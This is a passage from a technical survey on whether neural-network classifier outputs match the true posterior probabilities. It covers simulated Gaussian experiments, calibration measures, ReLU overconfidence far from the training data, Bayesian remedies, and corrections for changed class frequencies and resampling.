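The excess log loss is the network's log loss minus the log loss of the true posterior. Its expected value equals the average KL divergence, by the proof for cross-entropy. An estimate from sampled labels is noisy and can be negative. Dai and colleagues avoid this noise by averaging the KL formula over the test inputs, which requires no labels.

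Squared error and KL divergence can rank classifiers differently, so it's worth reporting both. In one experiment with simulated labels, *Deep Probability Estimation* compared two versions of its own training method. One had the lower squared error (0.0247 against 0.0252), and the other had the lower KL divergence (0.2468 against 0.2598).

Papers also differ in the direction of the KL divergence they use. Dai and colleagues use the version above, from the truth to the output, as does *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network*. Swapping p and q gives Σ q_k log(q_k/p_k), a different quantity that does not equal the excess log loss. If the true probability is 0.5 and the network reports 0.999, the first version is 2.76 nats and the second is 0.69. Grefsrud and colleagues describe their measure as the divergence "between" the estimated distribution and the long-run frequencies, which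 does not specify the direction. KL figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same direction.

### Doubling the logits

The earlier problem with two equally common classes, N(0,1) and N(3,1), can be solved by hand. In the true posterior, the class 1 logit exceeds the class 2 logit by 4.5 − 3x, which is 1.5 at x = 1.

If a network has learned these logits perfectly and we double them, the difference between the logits at x = 1 becomes 3, and the output for class 1 rises from 0.82 to 0.95. The sign of the difference never changes, so every decision stays the same and the error rate stays at 6.7%, the lowest that any classifier can reach on this problem.

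| x | True posterior of class 1 | Output after doubling | Squared error | KL, truth to output | KL, output to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.953 | 0.018 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At x = 1, the KL divergence from truth to output is 0.818 × log(0.818/0.953) + 0.182 × log(0.182/0.047) ≈ −0.125 + 0.246 ≈ 0.12 nats. At x = 0, the output is wrong by only 0.01, so the squared error is close to zero. The KL divergence is still 0.039 nats, because the network gives class 2 a probability of about 1 in 8,000 when the true probability is about 1 in 90.

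Averaged over the inputs that the process generates, the KL divergence is 0.046 nats and the root-mean-square error is 0.06. The expected log loss rises to 0.213 nats from 0.166 nats, the average entropy of the true posterior.

Ferrer and Ramos show that the same cross-entropy can come from distorted posteriors or from a harder problem. They took the correct posteriors for two Gaussian classes and made an overconfident version by multiplying their logarithms by 2.0, which has the same effect as doubling the logits. They made an underconfident version with a factor of 0.48. Neither change affected the error rate, but both raised the cross-entropy. They then generated a harder data set by increasing the variance of the Gaussians from 0.15 to 0.19. The correct posteriors for the harder data had the same cross-entropy as both distorted versions on the easier data.

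### Rare regions

Rare inputs carry little weight in an average over the process, so large errors there can go unnoticed. To address this, Grefsrud and colleagues calculated every measure once for the whole test set and once for its tail alone. Their inputs are points in a plane, and the class depends only on the distance from the centre, which follows a different gamma distribution for each class. In their first data set the tail begins at a distance of 30, and under the gamma distributions, about 6% of the inputs lie beyond that. A serious error confined to the tail would be diluted about sixteenfold in the overall average.

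At distances above 80, a random test set of 10,000 inputs from the same distributions would contain less than one input on average. Grefsrud and colleagues therefore placed 130 test points at distances between 80 and 120 and another 130 between 700 and 1,000. The posterior formula holds at any point, even one the process is unlikely to generate.

Drawing test points uniformly can also help in the middle of the data. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, uses two Gaussian classes centred at −μ and +μ but draws test inputs uniformly between −3 and 3. When the classes are well separated, most points drawn from the Gaussians have a posterior close to 0 or 1, and few fall in the uncertain region around zero.

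An even grid is worth adding when the question is about the shape of the learned function, or about inputs that are rare but important. It shouldn't replace the random test set, because an average over a grid isn't the excess log loss under the process, so the guarantees from the proofs don't apply to it. A large error at a distance of 1,000 shows how the network extrapolates, but it doesn't contradict the proofs, which put almost no constraint on outputs that far out.

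### Controls

A gap between output and posterior can come from too little data, too small a network, poor training or a mistake in the tester's code. Several controls help distinguish these causes.

The most basic test is to vary the size of the training set. Grefsrud and colleagues trained on seven sizes from 250 to 10,000 examples. An error caused by too little data should shrink as the set grows, while an error that levels off above zero suggests a problem with the network or the training. They also varied the networks, from one hidden layer of 20 units to eight layers of 2,000, and tried three learning rates.

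Training starts from random weights, so a single run is weak evidence. Grefsrud and colleagues trained each network 20 times and kept the run with the lowest loss on separate validation data. Keeping the best run is a reasonable way to measure how well a method can do, but only the spread over all the runs shows how often training goes wrong.

A simulation can also imitate unlimited data. The simplest way is to draw a new training set for every pass, or epoch. A tester can also keep the inputs fixed and redraw only the labels from the exact posterior each epoch. The same input then appears as class 1 in some epochs and class 2 in others, in proportion to its posterior probabilities, so memorising any one set of labels doesn't help the network. If the outputs match the posterior with redrawn labels but not with fixed ones, the mismatch came from memorising a finite sample. The network still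 has to estimate the posterior between the fixed inputs, so redrawing the labels removes label noise but not every effect of limited data.

The test itself also needs checking, to confirm that it detects outputs known to be wrong. One way is to train on the wrong prior. If class 1 makes up 80% of the training data in the two-Gaussian problem, the logit difference should increase by log 4, and the output at x = 1 should be 0.95. The test should show a clear error, because the equal-prior posterior there is 0.82. Another way is to use a loss whose minimum is known to differ from the true posterior, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues did with focal loss. In both cases the size of the error can be calculated from theory, which makes the check much stricter than only confirming that an error exists.

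The opposite check is to score the exact posterior as though it were a network's output. Its squared error and KL divergence from the exact posterior must both be zero. This check doesn't catch a mistake in the posterior formula, because the same mistake would appear on both sides of the comparison. Comparing the formula with class frequencies in a very large sample catches that kind of mistake.

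Grefsrud and colleagues add a null case, in which both classes have the same distribution. The inputs then contain no information about the class, so the posterior is exactly one half everywhere, even far from any training data, and any other output is an error.

### Testing the measures

We can also use known posteriors to test the calibration measures that people use when the true posteriors are unknown. Known posteriors are correct by construction, so a good measure should show no miscalibration when applied to them.

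Ferrer and Ramos did this without training a network. They generated Gaussian data with 80% of the samples in the first class, calculated the exact posteriors, and then made three distorted copies. For the first, they used the wrong prior, with 90% on the last class. For the second, they multiplied the log posteriors by 5 to imitate an overfitted network. For the third, they combined both faults.

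With two classes and 400 samples, expected calibration error showed a small error in the exact posteriors. This measure is calculated by sorting predictions into bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the fraction of labels. The test-set fractions stand in for the true probabilities, so chance variation in them counts as error. With ten classes and 2,000 samples, the usual multi-class version also ranked the severity of faults incorrectly, partly because it uses only the highest probability for each input.

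Ferrer and Ramos prefer to fit a simple correction to the outputs and measure how much the loss falls. When the correction rescaled the log posteriors and shifted each class by a constant, this test gave the right result for both the exact and the spoiled posteriors. When the correction was only a temperature, the test missed most of the damage from the wrong prior, because no single temperature can undo a shift toward one class. The comparison somewhat favours their method because, as they acknowledge, the more flexible correction can exactly reverse the faults they introduced, and a real network's errors may be harder to correct.

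Dai and colleagues found a similar false alarm with a stricter measure, the largest absolute error over many subgroups. When they estimated it from labels, it was above zero even for the true probabilities, because taking the maximum makes sampling noise look like miscalibration.

Leznik's SMECE differs from expected calibration error only in replacing the fraction of labels in each bin with the average true posterior. Leznik scored five formulas against the exact posterior for two Gaussian classes. The true posterior scored exactly 0 on SMECE at every sample size, but about 0.115 on ordinary expected calibration error with either 500 or 10,000 samples. An overconfident formula with three times the correct logit scored better on the ordinary measure, at about 0.04. Leznik concludes that the ordinary measure converges to the wrong answer.

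The experiment doesn't support that conclusion for labels drawn from the posterior. Leznik assigned class 1 to every x of at least zero and class 0 to the rest. Because x determines the label, the true probability of class 1 is always 0 or 1. The smooth Gaussian posterior is therefore miscalibrated for these labels, and the ordinary measure correctly rated the overconfident formula as better. Leznik concedes that with labels drawn from the posterior, the expected calibration error of the true posterior goes to zero as the sample grows. In Leznik's main setting, with 5,000 samples and ten bins, that error would be about 0.01.

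SMECE also averages within bins, so errors within a bin can still cancel. A formula that output 0.5 for every input would score zero on Leznik's test, apart from sampling variation, because the true posterior averages 0.5 between −3 and 3. Anyone who knows the posterior for each input can compare it with the output directly, without averaging within bins first.

### What toy data can say about photographs

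Good results on two Gaussians might not carry over to photographs. A photograph has thousands of pixels, its classes have no simple densities, and the networks that classify it are far larger than a one-dimensional problem requires. Grefsrud and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not represent the complexity of the real world, and warn against generalising beyond the cases they studied.

The objection matters much more when the outputs match the posterior than when they don't. "Softmax outputs are posterior probabilities" is a general claim, so one clear counterexample refutes it, however simple the data. A match shows only that the claim held for one process, one network and one way of training. Grefsrud and colleagues defend toy models on similar grounds, as a standard tool in the natural sciences for testing basic assumptions.

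A failed test means that some premise of the proofs was violated, not that the proofs are wrong, and the controls are there to find out which premise. It also doesn't show that a photo classifier fails in the same way. A small network may extrapolate badly along a line even if a large image network has no similar problem, and data on a line can't reveal problems that arise only with thousands of dimensions. Successes across many different processes are somewhat stronger evidence than a single success, but it is hard to say how much stronger, because nobody can measure how close any of those processes is to the one that produces photographs.

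Grefsrud and colleagues advise scientists to build toy data with the same mathematical properties as their own data. This is practical for measurements such as the length and weight of fish, but for photographs it would require a realistic likelihood for images that a tester can calculate. *Deep Probability Estimation* avoids this requirement by keeping real photographs as inputs and simulating only the labels.

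## Results on small simulated problems

On small simulated problems, the outputs of trained networks are usually close to the true posterior wherever training examples are plentiful. Most of the large errors are in regions where the simulation rarely produces examples. A network's output in those regions depends largely on how the network is built, so it can be correct even without training examples there, or it can be confidently wrong.

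### Early simulations

In 1991, Richard and Lippmann trained networks on two problems, each with a single input. One had three classes, all Gaussian with the same variance but different means. The other had two classes, each an equal mixture of two Gaussians. Class 1 had peaks at −4 and 2, and class 2 at −2 and 4, so the true probability of class 1 crosses one half three times, near −3, 0 and 3.

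Their main network had one hidden layer of 24 nodes and trained on 4,000 samples per class, seeing each sample only once. They compared its outputs with the true posteriors on graphs and gave no error figures. The curves were close wherever at least one class had a high density, and furthest apart where every class had a low density. The fit worsened when they cut the training set to 1,000 samples per class or the hidden layer to 4 nodes.

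This network had a separate sigmoid (a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1) for each class instead of a softmax, and it was trained on squared error. Its outputs nevertheless summed to nearly one for every input. Richard and Lippmann then repeated the test with a softmax and the loss −log q(y|x). The accuracy was about the same, though slightly better in the sparse region of the two-class problem. Every version needed a carefully chosen step size, so these results are for well-tuned networks, and a first attempt may do worse.

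In the sparse regions, accuracy depended heavily on the type of network. Richard and Lippmann also tried polynomial networks and radial basis function networks, whose hidden units respond only to inputs near a chosen centre. The sigmoid network came closest to the true posterior there. The polynomial networks' outputs were erratic, and the radial basis networks' outputs fell to zero whatever the true posterior was. Placing extra units in the sparse regions didn't help and often made the overall fit worse.

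In *Assessing Deep Neural Networks as Probability Estimators* (2021), Pan and colleagues found that the density of the inputs and the sparsity of data between classes affected the accuracy of the estimated probabilities more than the class priors did. This makes sense for a softmax classifier, because changing the priors only adds a constant to each logit, which the last layer's bias terms can usually absorb. The network has to learn the shape of the likelihoods from the examples. A very small prior would still be a problem, because it leaves few examples of that class.

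### A crossing that the network missed

*How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network* shows more clearly how sparse data causes errors. Xie trained networks on the two Gaussian problems described earlier and on a third, all with equally common classes, and plotted the outputs against the exact posterior during training. In the table, the second number in N(0,2) is the standard deviation. The crossings and the shares of samples follow from the formulas.

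| Class 1 | Class 2 | Where the posterior crosses 1/2 | Samples beyond the last crossing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | N(3,1) | 1.5 | 1 in 2 | Nearly identical after 100 batches |
| N(0,2) | N(1,1) | −0.18 and 2.85 | 1 in 18 | Reasonably accurate after 1,000 batches |
| N(0,2) | N(3,1) | 1.58 and 6.42 | 1 in 2,000 | Still clearly wrong after 10,000 batches |

The last two problems differ only in the mean of class 2, which is 1 in the first and 3 in the second. In both, class 1 is wider, so it is more probable at both ends of the line. With the mean at 3, the network learned the crossing at 1.58 within 1,000 batches but never properly learned the one at 6.42.

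The shape of the posterior is unlikely to be the main cause. Write the log-odds of class 1 as its logit minus the logit of class 2. With the mean of class 2 at 1, the true log-odds are

0.375(x − 1.33)² − 0.86

and with the mean at 3 they are

0.375(x − 4)² − 2.19

These are the same parabola in different positions, so a network that can fit one should be able to fit the other over a similar range.

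The data are distributed very differently around the two curves, though. When class 2 has mean 1, the right-hand crossing is at 2.85, and 7.7% of class 1 draws and 3.2% of class 2 draws lie beyond it. When class 2 has mean 3, the crossing is at 6.42, and only 0.067% of class 1 draws and 0.031% of class 2 draws lie beyond it. With batches of 100 samples, there would be an average of five or six examples past the crossing per batch in the easier problem, and about one every twenty batches in the harder one.

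Suppose a network follows the true posterior until the probability of class 1 reaches its lowest point, then stays flat instead of rising again. This mistake adds about 0.026 nats to the expected loss when class 2 has mean 1, but only about 0.0013 nats when it has mean 3, so correcting it lowers the loss about twenty times less in the second case. Choosing class 2 everywhere beyond 6.42 raises the error rate by less than 0.02 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

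Xie suggests sparse data as one possible reason for the failure, and the calculation supports that, but it doesn't rule out slow optimization as a contributing cause. One could check by drawing the inputs evenly between, say, −6 and 10 and then drawing each label from the exact posterior. This leaves the posterior at every x unchanged but supplies many more examples beyond 6.42. If the network then learned the crossing quickly, sparsity would be the explanation. Xie's post does not include this experiment.

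### Two inputs and six methods

Grefsrud and colleagues compared six methods on their two-dimensional data, where the class depends only on the distance r from the centre. Each method gives a class probability and an uncertainty about that probability.

Four of the methods use neural networks. A plain ensemble averages the outputs of 20 separately trained networks. A second ensemble adds a term to the loss (the "conflictual loss") that pushes different members toward different classes. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network 200 times, with different weights switched off at random, and averages the results. Evidential deep learning trains a network to output a distribution over class probabilities. The other two methods, a Gaussian process classifier and a Dirichlet process mixture model, are Bayesian and don't fix the number of parameters in advance. They often serve as a standard for uncertainty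 estimates but are hard to run on large problems.

All six gave estimates close to the true posterior in the bulk of the data, up to a distance of about 30 in the first data set (A) and about 20 in the second (B). The estimates got closer as the training set grew. This is a fair result for the networks, because the posterior is circular and a network given horizontal and vertical coordinates has to approximate the circle with flat pieces.

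In the tails of data set A, the networks at first gave too little probability to the class that dominates far out, and then too much. In the tails of data set B, they matched the true posterior almost perfectly. The Gaussian process and the mixture model gave estimates that were too close to one half in both tails.

The far-out test points were all at distances of 80 or more, where there were practically no training data. The networks nearly always gave the dominant class a probability of about 1 at these points. The exception was evidential deep learning on data set A, which gave noisy values around 0.9. An average of 20 softmax outputs can be close to 1 only if nearly all of them are, so the result for the plain ensemble also applies to its individual networks.

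The uncertainty estimates were almost no help in identifying unreliable probabilities. At the points farthest from the data, they were close to zero for every network except one ensemble whose members disagreed. For all six methods, the uncertainty was roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability, so an estimate near 1 had almost no uncertainty even when there were few data nearby.

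These results held across many settings. Some combinations of network size and learning rate produced less extreme probabilities far from the training data, but those networks also fitted the ordinary test data badly.

### Why the networks become certain

Grefsrud and colleagues' main networks use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

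Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that the softmax output for one class tends to 1 as an input moves away from the origin along a straight line, unless the fastest-growing logits have equal rates. The network's linear regions are convex and finite in number, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between two logits with different rates grows linearly with distance. If the rates differ by 0.5 per unit of distance, another 20 units adds 10 to the gap and multiplies the odds between the two classes by about 22,000.

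The theorem covers almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical weights in any region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition unless its output were constant. Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't help, because the gap still grows without limit, just more slowly.

The slopes in the last region determine which class ends up with the probability of 1. The theorem doesn't specify these slopes, which come from what the network learned at the edge of its data. In Xie's problem with the mean of class 2 at 3, the true probability of class 1 tends to 1 as x increases. A ReLU network that missed the crossing at 6.42 might still have slopes that favor class 2 there, and its probability for the wrong class would then keep rising with x.

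The theorem applies only if distance can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images. The theorem also describes behavior in the limit, which in principle might be too far away to matter. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) gives an example where it does matter. Its model predicts the course of the disease with time as one of the inputs, and on both synthetic and real data the predictions reach their limiting distribution only a few years after the last observations.

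Other kinds of network behave differently far from the training data, though not necessarily better. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks with a softmax approach equal probabilities for all classes there, because each hidden unit's output approaches zero far from its centre and the logits become equal. When Grefsrud and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, a function that levels off for large inputs, the probabilities far from the data settled around 0.8 instead of 1. The uncertainties sometimes rose with distance, but not consistently across data sets, and on data set A the estimates varied greatly with direction.

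### Extrapolating to the right posterior

The true posterior often does not meet what Hein and colleagues regard as a minimal requirement for any classifier, which is low confidence far from the training data. With the two classes N(0,1) and N(3,1), class 1 is practically certain at x = −10, so a classifier that reported a probability of one half there would be wrong.

The same reasoning accounts for the networks' success on data set B. Both classes in that data set have gamma-distributed distances with the same shape parameter, 3, and with scale parameters of 2 and 4. When we divide one density by the other, the powers of r cancel. The log-odds of the class with the larger scale are then

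r/4 − log 8

which is a straight line in r. Along any ray from the centre, a ReLU network eventually follows a straight line too, so it can continue the true log-odds into regions where it has no data.

In data set A the shape parameters are 5 and 3, and the powers of r don't cancel. The log-odds are r/3 − 2 log r plus a constant, which is a curve. A straight line can only approximate it, and just past the bulk of the data the difference is large enough to show. (The formula explains why the networks couldn't be exactly right. It doesn't explain why they were first too low and then too high.)

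*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a more general result by Xu and colleagues. ReLU networks converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin, so they fail to extrapolate most nonlinear targets, but they learn linear ones if the training data are diverse enough. *Exactness at Inference* attributes this success to a match between the form of the network and that of the process that generated the data. For a softmax classifier, the relevant target is the log-odds, which are linear for both equal-variance Gaussians and data set B.

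Even when the log-odds are curved, an error in them may hardly change the probability. At a distance of 80 in data set A, the true log-odds are about 18.5, but a network that reached only half that value would still output 0.9999. Very far from the data, almost nothing matters except the sign of the log-odds, as long as the true posterior also tends to 0 or 1. The accuracy of the slope matters most just beyond the data, where the true probability is still intermediate.

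However, the true posterior doesn't always become extreme. One example is two classes that follow Cauchy distributions, which have much heavier tails than Gaussians, with the same width and with centres at 0 and 3. The probability of class 1 is 0.09 at x = 3 and 0.48 at x = 100. It approaches one half as x increases, because the two densities become almost equal. A ReLU network that satisfies the condition of the theorem must give the wrong probabilities when x is large enough.

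Grefsrud and colleagues tested this kind of posterior with a null case, in which the two classes are identical. A network should output one half here, whether it had learned the process or was only reflecting its lack of information. Instead, the plain ensemble, the conflictual ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout gave probabilities far from the data that varied greatly with the settings and the direction. Evidential deep learning output one half for some settings, but with an uncertainty close to zero.

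This result makes the success on data set B less impressive. The networks' extreme outputs were correct there because the true posterior was also extreme. When the true posterior was not extreme, the networks still often produced extreme outputs, and their uncertainty estimates did not distinguish the two cases. A user who doesn't know the form of the true log-odds cannot tell from the output alone whether the extrapolation is right.

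### Matching the process or expressing ignorance

People who test a classifier far from its training data may want its output to match either the posterior of the generating process or the posterior predictive, and it can match one without matching the other. The posterior of the generating process may well be 0.999 at a point where no data exist, while the posterior predictive reflects how little information the training data provide about that point.

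Grefsrud and colleagues show the conflict with a simple formula. Suppose that N items have been observed at some input, s of them from class 1, and that the prior over the underlying frequency is a symmetric beta distribution with parameter α. The posterior predictive probability of class 1 is then

(s + α) / (N + 2α)

With α = 0 this is the observed frequency, which on average equals the long-run frequency, but the formula is undefined when there are no data. Any positive α gives one half when N = 0, but it also pulls all other estimates toward one half. If 90 of 100 items belong to class 1, the estimate is 0.89 with α = 1 and 0.83 with α = 10. The pull disappears as N grows, so it mainly affects sparse regions, where it may be desirable.

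At points far from the training data, the mixture model gave probabilities near one half when trained on little data and closer to 1 when trained on more. Grefsrud and colleagues see this shift as a fault, probably a numerical one, because the model's prior should give one half wherever there are no data. If the aim is to estimate the generating process, however, the shift is an improvement, since the true posterior at those distances is practically 1.

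The posterior predictive far from the data depends on what one assumes about the functions that could have produced the labels, so it need not be one half either. If both classes are known to be Gaussian with equal variance, the log-odds must follow a straight line. If the data then show that the slope is −3, give or take 0.1, one can be nearly certain about class 1 at x = −10 without any examples there. The Gaussian process in Grefsrud and colleagues' study rests on a much weaker assumption, that the function is smooth and has a limited amplitude. Under that assumption, data in one place provide almost no information about distant places, so the estimate returns to one half.

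One of the main replies to Hein and colleagues' theorem also holds only under certain assumptions. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the single trained setting of the weights with a Gaussian distribution around it and average the outputs. Using a standard approximation to this average, they prove for two classes that confidence far from the data stays below a limit that is less than 1. Doing this for only the last layer of weights is enough. The approximation also leaves every decision unchanged, so the network loses no accuracy.

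The more uncertain the weights are, the further the limit lies below 1. Suppose the log-odds are wx and the slope w has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. For very large x, almost every plausible slope gives an output close to 0 or 1, so the average output approaches the probability that w is positive, which is 0.977. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is indistinguishable from 1. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a wider prior over the weights can lower confidence far from the training data. It also lowers confidence near the data, where the original outputs may have been right, so they advise against making the prior as wide as possible.

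*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, extends this work. In an ordinary Bayesian ReLU network, the variance of the logit grows with the square of the distance from the data. Its standard deviation therefore grows at the same rate as its mean, and the confidence levels off instead of falling. The extension adds an infinite set of ReLU features, which make the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then outgrows the mean, and the averaged output tends to one half. On data set B, this would replace a correct extrapolation with a probability near one half, which is reasonable for someone who doesn't know the process that generated the data but is further from the true posterior.

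Methods that approximate the posterior predictive can also do so poorly. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) tested whether popular approximations for Bayesian neural networks update on new data as Bayesian models should. On synthetic regression problems and real image classification tasks, several common methods, including the Laplace approximation that Kristiadi and colleagues use in their experiments, updated inconsistently and lost information from old data when new data arrived in sequence. An output that becomes less confident far from the data may therefore not be a posterior predictive probability.

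Hein and colleagues' remedy is to train the network to give equal probabilities on noise images, which make up half of each training batch. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on some unrelated images, while test error on the original task stayed about the same. But the programmer chose the equal probabilities, and they don't come from the process that produced the real images. The softmax output can still match the posterior for real images, as long as the noise never resembles them.

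A classifier can also leave the class probability unchanged and report separately how familiar the input is. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to genetic changes, builds on a model that estimates the density of the network's internal representation of the input and uses that density as a measure of evidence. Under mild conditions on the network, this evidence shrinks to zero far from the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues likewise suggest density estimation for detecting unusual inputs, because a network trained only to predict the class may never learn how common its inputs are. For data set B at a distance of 100, a classifier could then report a probability of 0.999, which is close to the true posterior, along with a warning that there was no training data there.

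## Which posterior is learned: class frequencies and missing classes

A network can also give wrong probabilities where it had plenty of training data, if the training set has a different mix of classes from the inputs it later receives. Training moves the outputs toward the posterior of the process that produced the training examples. That posterior depends on how common each class was in the training set, and it leaves out any class that had no examples.

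Researchers often choose the class frequencies. A case-control study might measure 500 people with a disease and 500 without it, even though only one person in twenty has it. A network trained on these measurements learns the probability of disease in a population where half the people have the disease.

### Correcting for different class frequencies

Let p_t(k) be the prior of class k in the training set and p(k) its prior where the network will be used. If the likelihoods p(x|k) are the same in both places, the ideal output after training is proportional to p(x|k) p_t(k). Dividing by p_t(k) removes the training prior, and multiplying by p(k) puts in the new one. The results no longer sum to one, so the last step is to divide by their total:

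p(k|x) = [p(k)/p_t(k)] p_t(k|x) / Σ_j [p(j)/p_t(j)] p_t(j|x)

Suppose a network is trained on equal numbers of patients with and without a disease, then used where 5% of patients have it. The network gives one patient a 0.80 probability of disease. Multiplying each output by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its training frequency gives 0.80 × 0.05/0.50 = 0.08 for disease and 0.20 × 0.95/0.50 = 0.38 for no disease. Dividing 0.08 by the sum of the two, 0.46, gives a corrected probability of 0.17.

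The correction adds log[p(k)/p_t(k)] to each logit. With two classes, this shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every input, −2.94 in this example. The correction can also magnify errors in the original outputs. For example, outputs of 0.99 and 0.999 from a model trained on balanced classes differ by only 0.009, but the correction changes them to 0.84 and 0.98.

Richard and Lippmann recommended this correction in 1991 and pointed out that the new priors can come from data with labels but no inputs. For example, the prior for a disease can come from health statistics, and a speech recogniser's prior for each word can come from word counts in text. Ferrer's *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes another solution from speaker verification, where a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. These systems commonly report the likelihood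 ratio, p(x|2)/p(x|1), and the user supplies the priors.

### Estimating unknown frequencies

The new priors are sometimes unknown. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), estimate them from unlabelled new inputs. Their method uses the fact that the correct posterior for a class, averaged over all inputs, equals the prior of that class. It starts with the training priors and averages the network's outputs over the new inputs to get the next estimate of the priors. It then corrects the original outputs using this estimate, averages the corrected outputs, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This is an instance of the EM algorithm, a standard way to maximise a likelihood when some data, here the labels, are missing.

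In the earlier problem with classes N(0,1) and N(3,1), suppose class 1 makes up half the training data but only 20% of the new data. The exact training posteriors for class 1 average 26% over the new inputs, so the first round lowers the estimate from 50% to 26%. With enough data, later rounds bring it to 20%.

Saerens and colleagues tested the method on Breiman's ringnorm problem, which has 20 measurements and two Gaussian classes. They trained a softmax network with 10 hidden units on 500 examples of each class, then applied it to sets of 1,000 new cases with different class frequencies. The method's estimate of the prior of class 1 averaged 14.7% when the true prior was 10%, and 85.6% when it was 90%. An older method based on the network's error rates gave 18.1% and 80.9%. At the 10% prior, correcting the outputs with the estimated prior raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the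 94.0% achieved with the true prior.

They could also calculate the exact posteriors, and the network's outputs were not very close to them. The mean absolute error was about 0.11 with 1,000 training examples and 0.20 with 100. Still, when the true prior was 20%, the estimate was 22.0% with the larger training set and 24.9% with the smaller one. An average over many inputs can be fairly accurate even when the individual probabilities aren't, because some of the errors cancel. Correcting the priors doesn't remove the individual errors.

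*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) accounts for this problem on CIFAR-10. The network's probabilities were miscalibrated even without a change in class frequencies, so shifting each log probability by a constant was not enough. The paper therefore also rescales the log probabilities.

### When the correction makes things worse

The correction assumes that p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, is the same as before and only the class frequencies have changed. This is reasonable if researchers chose the training examples purely by class. It fails if, say, the training patients came from a hospital and the new ones come from a screening programme, where the same disease is usually milder.

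Class frequencies can also change because the mix of inputs has changed. Suppose a disease affects 10% of old patients and 1% of young ones, and a classifier's only input is the patient's age group. Half of the training patients are old, so the disease rate in the training data is 5.5%. At a new clinic, 90% of patients are old, so the rate is 9.1%. The correct probability for an old patient is still 10%, but correcting the classifier's output for the higher disease rate would raise it to 16%.

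The method of Saerens and colleagues would do far worse here. It assumes that old people make up the same share of the ill, and the same share of the healthy, as in the training data. Under that assumption, the clinic would have so many old patients only if about 98% of its patients were ill. The method would then give an old patient a 0.99 probability of disease. The user can't tell from unlabelled inputs alone which kind of change has occurred, and so has to know something about how the two populations differ.

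### Class weights and resampling

People often change the class frequencies on purpose when one class is rare. If only 1% of cases are positive, a model that calls every case negative is right 99% of the time, which many people see as a fault in the training data. They may give the rare class more weight in the loss, discard examples of the common class (undersampling) or repeat examples of the rare one (oversampling).

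A class weight w_k multiplies the cross-entropy for every example of class k. At an input with true probabilities p_k, the expected loss becomes −Σ w_k p_k log q_k. Dividing this by Σ w_j p_j doesn't move the minimum, and it turns the factors w_k p_k into numbers that sum to one. Gibbs' inequality then applies as before, and the minimum is at

q_k = w_k p_k / Σ_j w_j p_j

This is the posterior for a process in which the prior of class k is proportional to w_k p(k). Weighting classes by the inverse of their frequencies therefore gives the same outputs as training on equally common classes. Random undersampling and oversampling have the same effect on the expected loss, because they also change each class's contribution without changing p(x|y). In all three cases, the formula for changed priors recovers the original posterior if the network has reached the minimum.

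van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested resampling with logistic regression, which is equivalent to a two-class softmax classifier with a single layer. They simulated normally distributed measurements, calculated each case's true probability with a logistic function and drew the outcome from it. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to a model's log-odds to make its average prediction correct. A negative intercept means that the predictions are too high.

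If a model trained on balanced data learned its posterior exactly, the intercept would equal the log of the event's true odds. The observed intercepts agree well with this value.

| True frequency of the event | Predicted intercept | Median intercepts after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |

Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. Refitting only the intercept on the original data corrected the resampled models in almost every scenario. The exception was a model with 24 measurements that, after undersampling, was trained on only about 25 cases of each class.

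Resampling didn't help the models separate the classes either. In a case study of ovarian tumours, about 20% of them malignant, a model trained on the original data found only 31% of the cancers when it flagged women with a probability of cancer above 0.5. Resampling raised this to about 70%, but so did keeping the original model and lowering the threshold to 0.192, the frequency of cancer in the training data. Lowering the threshold keeps the probabilities correct, and a doctor can choose another threshold if the consequences of a mistake change.

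Results are less consistent for other types of model. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated two Gaussian classes in 18 scenarios and compared six algorithms, none of them a neural network. When one class was rare, rebalancing generally made the estimated risks too high. Adjusting the intercept afterwards often didn't fully correct them, because the predictions were also too extreme or too moderate. The exception was random oversampling with random forests, which average many decision trees. This combination was often well calibrated in the simulations, but not on records from intensive care.

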